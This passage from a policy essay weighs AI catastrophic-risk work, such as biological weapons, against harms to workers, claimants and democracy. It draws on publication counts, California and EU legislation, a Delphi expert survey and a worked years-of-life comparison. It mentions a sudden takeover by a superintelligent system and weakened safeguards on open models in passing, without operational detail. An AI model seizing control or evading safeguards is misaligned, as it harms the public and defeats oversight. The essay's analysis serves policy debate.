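No single figure shows how much is spent protecting workers and benefit claimants from unfair decisions. Employment tribunals, equality regulators and benefits appeals provide this protection whether or not software made the decision, and AI rarely appears in their budgets. Counting only money labelled "AI" therefore understates what workers and claimants get. But a tribunal with a large budget may have nobody who can examine a hiring model, while the institute employs people who can test AI models for biological risks.

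### What researchers publish

Counts of AI safety papers depend heavily on how safety is defined. *Brainrot* (2026), which uses a broad definition that includes discrimination, found about 600 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. The two main topics were discrimination and hate speech, and "information hazards", such as leaks of private data. Threats from malicious actors came third, with substantially fewer papers. So work on misuse has not pushed out work on discrimination at these conferences.

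Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, treat safety and ethics as separate fields. They used keywords to sort papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were within the same field.

The even totals count against the idea that safety has displaced ethics. The separation between the two fields is harder to interpret. If researchers rarely move between them, safety grants may not draw many away from ethics. But the fields can still compete for university posts and conference places, and researchers who never work together are less likely to notice that they could use the same methods.

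Companies' choice of research topics supports the critics better. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. Of these papers, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. The companies concentrated on testing models and training them to behave as intended before release. Research on bias came almost entirely from the universities. Only about 4% of the companies' papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with a set of risks from AI in use, such as misinformation, medical errors and copyright violations.

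Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises unlikely catastrophes, but their count can't show how much each contributes. Even if nobody feared a pandemic, a company would have a reason not to publish evidence that its product discriminates, because someone could use that evidence in court.

These counts provide little evidence about the two harms most in dispute. The list of risks that Strauss and colleagues searched for included neither lost jobs nor weapons. They also excluded system cards, where companies publish many of their weapons tests. Economists publish most of their work on employment in journals and working papers, which the conference counts leave out. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds that labour conditions feature much more in the AI ethics literature than in the safety literature, and that only the safety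 literature discusses catastrophic risks. This division of labour doesn't show that either subject grew at the other's expense.

### Two bills in California

In September 2025 California's legislature passed both SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, and SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers when software made decisions about them, and to have a person review automated decisions to dismiss or discipline them. So the bill on catastrophic risk did not stop the legislature from passing the workers' bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7 two weeks later.

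California's governor agreed that unregulated software could harm workers but called the bill's restrictions "overly broad", according to Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. He objected to making businesses give notice of "even the most innocuous tools", and to limiting the use of customer ratings, which he thought could stop companies from rewarding good staff. He also wanted to see first how well new privacy regulations worked, and none of these reasons concerned weapons or catastrophe.

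The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, tried again, and on 30 September 2026 Newsom signed the new version, SB 947. Suppose a warehouse program rates a packer as too slow and recommends dismissing her. From July 2027, an employer who relies primarily on that recommendation must have a person check it against other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. The employer can't use the recommendation if the other evidence doesn't support it. The employer must also tell the packer in writing that software was the main basis for the decision, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the software used.

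The earlier bill covered far more than the new law. It would have applied to hiring, promotions and almost every other employment decision, and to independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). It would also have required employers, in most cases, to give notice before using such software. The new law does not help a job applicant rejected by a screening program, as Derek Mobley says he was.

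Newsom signed two related laws at the same time. One bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions. The other requires employers to disclose in official layoff notices if automation wholly or substantially caused the layoffs, and to say which jobs it replaced and where. These notices should give economists better information than the reasons companies now volunteer when they announce job cuts.

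### Europe's delay

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

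The rules for developers of the most powerful models, which include assessing CBRN risks, have applied since August 2025. Protections for European job applicants will therefore start more than two years later than those rules. The delay explains only part of this gap, because the original act already set an earlier date for the rules on models.

Before the Bletchley summit, British officials left bias and automation to other forums, assuming those forums would deal with them. The delay to the European rules also undermines that assumption, because the rules come from one of the strongest of those forums. That would be a reason to hurry the rules, but it doesn't show that work on weapons slowed them down.

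### Does lobbying explain these outcomes better?

Employers and technology companies had a much clearer motive than safety groups to oppose rules on automated decisions. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 7, and the bill that replaced it lacked several provisions that would have affected businesses most. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 companies publicly asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act.

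Newsom had treated a safety bill the same way. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have placed stricter duties on developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. A year later he signed the narrower SB 53. On both safety and workers' rights, he rejected a broad bill that businesses disliked and accepted a weaker one the following year. If catastrophic risk had been crowding out workers' rights, it would be odd for supporters of safety rules to meet the same obstacle.

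This is an inference from the pattern, since Newsom gave other reasons for his vetoes and may have meant them. The European case is also less clear. The companies there wanted to delay both the high-risk duties and the rules on powerful models, but only the high-risk duties were postponed. Officials may have defended the rules on catastrophic risk more firmly than those on work, which would be a mild form of crowding out. Timing could also explain the difference, because the rules on models took effect a month after the companies' letter, and duties that haven't started are easier to postpone.

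The critics have a stronger case about the remits of public bodies. Weapons stayed on the list for the British and American institutes and in the European code, while discrimination was excluded or demoted. But the weapons priority may have been more a justification for these changes than their cause. An American administration that disliked research on bias would probably have ended it anyway.

### Unions and safety groups

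In 2023 the unions behind the Bletchley letter dismissed existential risk as speculation. A year later the actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined safety groups in urging Newsom to sign SB 1047. Senator Sanders, an ally of the unions, also has a bill to ban superintelligence, an aim that many safety campaigners share.

Labour's main successes in California came through its own campaigns. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that the state's federation of unions backed SB 947, and that the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, attributed the result to "letting workers lead". TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) quotes her praising four new laws that limit AI at work.

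Some safety groups have moved towards the critics' concerns. According to Manifund, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risks, gave $1 million to HITRECORD, a platform for creative collaboration. It also pays people to make videos and other media about AI, and now gives priority to the industry's "race-to-replace" as well as to loss of control. One of its founders, Anthony Aguirre, helped start the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair".

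Both sides have reasons to want outside inspectors, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They are likely to disagree about open models. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) offered $10 million for community projects on education, work and the arts, and said that projects built around AI models would get priority if they used open ones. An open model lets a union or an artists' group avoid depending on a few large companies, but its safeguards against weapons misuse are easier to remove than a closed model's.

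## How can such different harms be compared?

Donors and legislators can't pay for everything, so they have to compare a possible epidemic with a lost job or a wrongly stopped benefit payment. One common method is to compare expected harm, which is the size of each harm multiplied by its probability. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks this way and divide their effort in proportion.

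Comparing expected harms requires a probability for each harm and a common unit to measure them in, and both are hard to find here. There is no documented case of AI helping someone cause an epidemic, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. People also don't agree on how many unfair dismissals are as bad as one death. Expected harm ignores who suffers, too, which many people think matters.

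### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues tried to make up for the lack of records by asking people who study the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous responses and reasons. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

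The researchers listed 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. Each level had examples for ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. The top three levels were:

- *Substantial*: 1 to 99 deaths, or a loss of $1 million to $100 million.
- *Severe*: up to a million deaths, a loss of $100 million to $10 billion, or an authoritarian takeover.
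- *Catastrophic*: more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

One expert on discrimination put 70 points on substantial harm, 30 on severe harm and none on catastrophe. Others in the field evidently expected much worse, because the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from discrimination was above 5%.

The experts gave one set of answers for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

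| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic measures | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21% | 12% | 84 |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 80 |
| Inequality and worse employment | Over 10% | 11% | 66 |
| Devaluation of human effort | Over 5% | 5–10% | 51 |
| Unfair discrimination | Over 5% | 5–10% | 100 |

The ranges for devaluation and discrimination come from two general results. With pragmatic measures, the experts still gave every risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, but they gave only five risks more than 10%, and devaluation and discrimination were not among them. Three of those five are in the table. The other two are environmental harm and AI systems with dangerous capabilities, both at 12%.

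The experts put weapons near the top, but not clearly above concentrated power. The estimates were 21% for weapons (95% interval about 15% to 27%) and 18% for power (about 12% to 25%), so the difference could easily be chance. Their average severity ratings were almost equal, at 3.49 and 3.47 out of 5. With pragmatic measures, weapons, power and unemployment were practically tied.

A government could use a threshold instead of a ranking. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reach that level. A government that followed this rule would have to act on weapons, power and unemployment, regardless of which was largest.

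### Problems with the percentages

The weapons category covers malware and autonomous weapons as well as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so a computer virus that cost banks $100 billion would count in the same way as an engineered pandemic. An expert who expected only the computer virus could still have given the category a high score. The 21% is therefore an estimate for the whole category, and we can't tell from the published ratings how much of it is due to CBRN weapons.

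The Delphi severity scale also treats very unequal outcomes as equal. *Catastrophic* harm could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a risk model from the research organisation GovAI, equates $100 billion with about 12,000 deaths. At that rate, a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of more than $8 trillion. The scale rates 12,000 deaths as only *severe*, although it rates a loss of $100 billion as *catastrophic*.

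This makes it easier for economic harms to reach the top level. If a million workers each lost $100,000 in lifetime earnings, the total would be $100 billion, and the experts could call it a catastrophe even if nobody died. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, experts who could imagine several types of harm had to use the most severe one. But the scale may understate political harms. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

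The ratings are also hard to compare because the experts rated only the risks in their own fields. The 84 who rated weapons and the 66 who rated unemployment were different groups, though they probably overlapped. People often choose a field because they think it is important, so each group may have exaggerated its own danger by a different amount.

One question avoided this problem by showing all the experts all 24 risks and having them choose up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, and concentrated power came second, with 23.5%. The order is the same as before, and the gap is again small.

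The percentages may also be too high overall. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because they didn't ask the experts for an overall chance and the catastrophes are probably correlated. But they acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

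### A worked example

An epidemic and job losses can be compared more directly by counting the years of life that would be lost to each. The example below illustrates this with published figures where they exist and assumptions where they don't. It is not an estimate of how much harm AI will do.

The figures for the epidemic come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists gave similar answers.

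The figure for job losses comes from *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009), which matched Pennsylvania workers' employment records from the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. Among men who had been with their employer for a long time, death rates in the year after they lost their jobs were 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later they were still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase lasted for the rest of a man's life, losing his job at 40 would shorten it by 1 to 1.5 years.

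The calculation has four steps:

1. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, an increase of 1.2 percentage points.
2. Suppose the epidemic would kill 2.1 million people, and each would otherwise have lived another 40 years. It would then cost 84 million years of life.
3. Multiply 84 million by 1.2%. The expected loss is about 1 million years of life.
4. Suppose AI also puts a million people out of work, and each loses one year of life. That loss is 1 million years too.

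On these assumptions, the epidemic is a greater expected harm than the job losses only if it would kill more than about 2.1 million people. In one scenario from the GovAI model, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0% and adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies that an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people. A differently worded summary, also titled *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths, which implies 2 million. Both figures are close enough to 2.1 million that small changes in the assumptions can determine which expected harm is greater.

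### How the ranking flips

The table changes one assumption at a time and shows how many people the epidemic would have to kill for the two harms to be equal.

| Changed assumption | Deaths at which the harms are equal |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 million |
| AI adds 0.3 percentage points of risk, not 1.2 | 8.3 million |
| The epidemic mainly kills older people, who lose 10 years each | 8.3 million |
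| Each displaced worker loses 1.5 years | 3.1 million |
| Each displaced worker loses three months | 520,000 |
| AI displaces 100,000 workers | 210,000 |
| AI displaces 10 million workers | 21 million |

Someone who expects an epidemic to kill 3 million people would therefore rank weapons above jobs in the original example. They would rank jobs first if AI only doubled the existing risk, or if it displaced 10 million workers. All of these assumptions are within the range that informed people debate.

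The job losses in the example are also larger than any on record. American employers blamed AI for about 142,000 of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2026. If those were all the workers AI displaced, the harms would be equal at about 300,000 deaths. But the count of job cuts covers only one country, while the epidemic could start anywhere.

The comparison also depends on the period it covers. The 1.2-point increase in risk is for a single year. If the higher risk lasted for ten years and the million workers lost their jobs only once, the harms would be equal at about 210,000 deaths. If another million lost their jobs in each of those years, the figure would go back to 2.1 million.

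An average can also hide large differences between outcomes. Suppose nine out of ten such epidemics would kill 200,000 people and the tenth would kill 20 million. The average toll is then about 2.2 million, just enough to put the epidemic first, although most epidemics would kill less than a tenth of that. Nearly all the expected harm comes from the rare worst case, or tail risk, which researchers know least about.

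Both sets of figures also have weaknesses. The experts made their forecasts before the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant advantage was published, so they may have relied too much on a written test. If so, 1.5% is too high. They also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most thought that models would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so within months of the survey, which suggests that the experts didn't foresee how soon their more dangerous scenarios would apply.

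The forecasts also fit poorly with the Delphi study. A risk of 1.5% a year comes to about 7% over five years. That is a third of the 21% that the Delphi panel gave to weapons and cyberattacks, even though the forecasts are for an epidemic with a tenth as many deaths. Either most of the 21% comes from cyberattacks and other weapons, or the two panels disagree.

Sullivan and von Wachter studied long-serving men, many of whom would have had trouble finding a similar job. A young translator who loses a client may recover much faster. AI also seems to affect young Americans mainly by reducing hiring, and a study of people who lost jobs can't show what happens to those who never got one. But the example counts only deaths, so it leaves out the poverty, depression and effects on children that come with unemployment, as well as lasting illness among people who survive the epidemic. It also leaves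 out the many people who would lose their jobs because of a large epidemic.

### Who bears the harm, and who accepted the risk?

A million people who lose one year each lose the same total as 25,000 people who lose 40 years each. Someone who thinks society should first help those who lose most will be more concerned about the 25,000. Someone who cares most about people who are already badly off might give the displaced workers extra weight, if most of them were poor. The sum can include such judgements, for example by counting a poor person's lost year twice, but it can't show what the weight should be.

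In the Delphi study, the experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing them to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. A company that ranks risks by how much they might harm the company can easily overlook the harm to everyone else.

Large companies' public documents are consistent with this. *Unmitigated?*, a companion study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), examined documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Five risks made up more than half of those the companies acknowledged: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Almost none of the companies acknowledged the concentration of power, which the experts had ranked among the most severe risks. A company can be sued for discrimination or hacked by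 criminals, but it may well profit from gaining power.

The study covered only publicly listed companies, which leaves out several leading AI developers, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it in public. Still, the results show that some of the critics' concerns, including discrimination and creative work but not power, already get more attention from business than their absence from the safety frameworks would suggest.

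Consent makes the comparison harder still. A trawlerman knows that his job is dangerous and can ask for higher pay. Neither the victims of an epidemic nor most displaced workers had such a choice. But societies accept some losses that people never agreed to. If a better bakery opens across the street, the old baker may lose his living, and the law usually gives him no claim against the new one. Defenders of automation can say that a translator who loses work to a machine is in the same position. Critics can answer that the new baker didn't learn his trade by copying the old one's recipes, whereas creators accuse AI companies of training models on their work without permission.

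Violations of basic rights are the hardest harms to compare with others. Suppose a government could save €10 million by letting a program accuse 1,000 parents of fraud, knowing that most were innocent, and could spend the money on vaccines that would save more years of life than the parents would lose. If only expected harm mattered, the government should do it. Most people would say that it must not, however many years of life the vaccines would save. Müller and Spielkamp's objection to such calculations implies that a government must not commit an injustice to pay for something else. It doesn't settle how a government should divide its money between preventing two harms when it is causing neither.

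### Certainty and reversibility

The sum accounts for uncertainty only if its probabilities are reliable. If they are, a 1% chance of losing 100 million years of life is as bad as the certain loss of one million years. But the probabilities are themselves very uncertain. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament, reports that the median biorisk expert put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) put it at 0.01%. For a smaller catastrophe, the two groups gave 3% and 0.8%. They therefore differed by a factor of about four on the smaller catastrophe and a hundred on extinction, the outcome with the most lives at stake.

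Laboratory trials don't remove this uncertainty, because they measure only some of the steps between a chatbot and an epidemic. By contrast, a court can count the people Robodebt wrongly billed.

Some people conclude that a government should deal with known harms first, which is sensible if it has no reason to believe the forecast or can wait for more evidence without much danger. Otherwise, it could spend some money measuring the risk. A $2 million laboratory trial is cheap if the result could change how a government spends hundreds of millions.

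Whether people can undo a harm also matters, but adding this to the sum separately may count it twice. The example already counts all 40 years that each victim loses, which is a large number because death is permanent. Permanence deserves extra weight when a harm also removes future choices. An extinct species can't return, and citizens who lose the power to change their government may also lose the means of getting it back.

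### What would one more unit of effort achieve?

The next dollar may do more good if it is spent on a smaller harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending $100 million on checking DNA orders would save an expected 400,000 years of life, and that a second $100 million would save only 16,000, because the first had paid for the most useful checks. If a programme for displaced workers could save 20,000 years for the same price, the first $100 million should go to DNA checks and the second to the workers, even if epidemics are by far the greater danger. Dividing effort in proportion to expected harm, as ISO 31000 advises, could therefore waste money.

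The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how safeguards would affect the yearly risk of an epidemic. Their median estimate was originally 0.3%, and it rose to 1.25% when they supposed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when they also supposed that the most advanced models had to be closed, that companies had protected these models against attempts to get past their filters, and that major economies required DNA suppliers to check customers and orders.

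If an epidemic would kill 2 million people, the 0.85-point reduction would prevent an expected 17,000 deaths a year. That is a strong argument for these safeguards if they work as well as the experts assumed. But the same estimate limits the case for going further. With the safeguards in place, AI would add only 0.1 points of risk, and an epidemic would have to kill 25 million people for that risk to equal the harm to the million displaced workers in the example.

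Governments are not yet in that position. People can still download capable open models, and DNA suppliers in most countries don't face the checks that the experts imagined. So additional effort against biological weapons may still achieve a lot, especially if it goes to checking DNA orders rather than adding another filter to a chatbot that already has several.

There is no comparable estimate for jobs or democracy. In the Delphi study, pragmatic measures reduced the estimated chance of catastrophe by about nine percentage points for weapons and seven for concentrated power. Weapons might be slightly easier to deal with, though Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a higher starting figure can fall by more. They also didn't ask what any measure would cost or which ones would work, and each expert could imagine a different set of measures.

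The people who could use the extra money also differ from one harm to another. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, suggests that some dangers need safeguards on models and also competition policy and labour protections. An AI company's biologists can't provide these last two, but a legislature or a foundation can choose whether to pay for biologists or labour lawyers.

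### Could lost work and weaker democracy become a catastrophe?

The worked example treats the harm from job losses as additive, so displacing a million workers is a million times as bad as displacing one. Some researchers think widespread job loss could be worse than that.

According to Saeri and colleagues' summary, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that power is spread among people today partly because economies, states and cultures need human labour, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can take their money elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI replaces people in each of these roles, the checks they provide may weaken.

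A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and at work, and it can't ignore a general strike for long. If AI companies paid most of the taxes instead, it would lose little revenue from a strike. Elections might continue, but politicians would lose less by disregarding the results. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each employer would replace its staff with AI after its competitors had done so, and each government agency would do the same to save money.

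Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the second kind, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

Her argument also affects the comparison with weapons. The number of people an epidemic kills depends on whether the public believes health officials, whether hospitals' computers work and whether the government is competent. A country in which AI had damaged all three might lose many more people to the same virus. In that case, protecting democratic institutions would also reduce the expected harm from biological weapons, so the harm to democracy and the harm from weapons could not be estimated separately.

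If either argument is right, weapons aren't the only threat of catastrophe, so safety researchers need another reason to put them first. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be about as bad as 100 million deaths. In that case, it would deserve as much concern as an attack that killed a million people, even if it were only a hundredth as likely.

One objection is that people have political power for reasons other than their work. Pensioners don't work, but politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. The reply is that pensioners live among millions of workers whom the state still needs, and most of those workers expect to retire one day. The example of pensioners is therefore only partly reassuring, because nobody has seen what happens to voters' influence in a country where hardly anyone's work is needed.

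Governments might also respond in time. They could tax AI companies and share the proceeds, give citizens a stake in the companies, or require that certain public offices be held by humans. A slow danger leaves time for such measures that an epidemic would not. But the measures depend on citizens still having enough influence to demand them, and the companies that gained most would have the money to resist. American payroll records don't show that the process has gone far, since total employment has kept growing, but they can't be used to predict whether it will.

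Critics of longtermism may find it awkward to argue that lost jobs could lead to permanent dictatorship. No one has measured the chance of this, and the chain of causes is at least as long as the one from a chatbot to an epidemic. Anyone who rejects forecasts of extinction because nobody can check the probabilities should be equally sceptical of this one. The Delphi panel's 18% for concentrated power doesn't measure this chance, because it covers only the years to 2030 and includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as the loss of political control.

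Even someone who accepts the argument might not support the policies that critics want most. Royalties would help illustrators, and insurance would help workers who had to take a lower-paid job, but neither would restore people's power to halt the economy by refusing to work. A government could generously compensate everyone who lost a job and still no longer need its citizens. Preventing gradual disempowerment would take different measures, such as limits on how much of the state AI can run, or public ownership of some AI systems.
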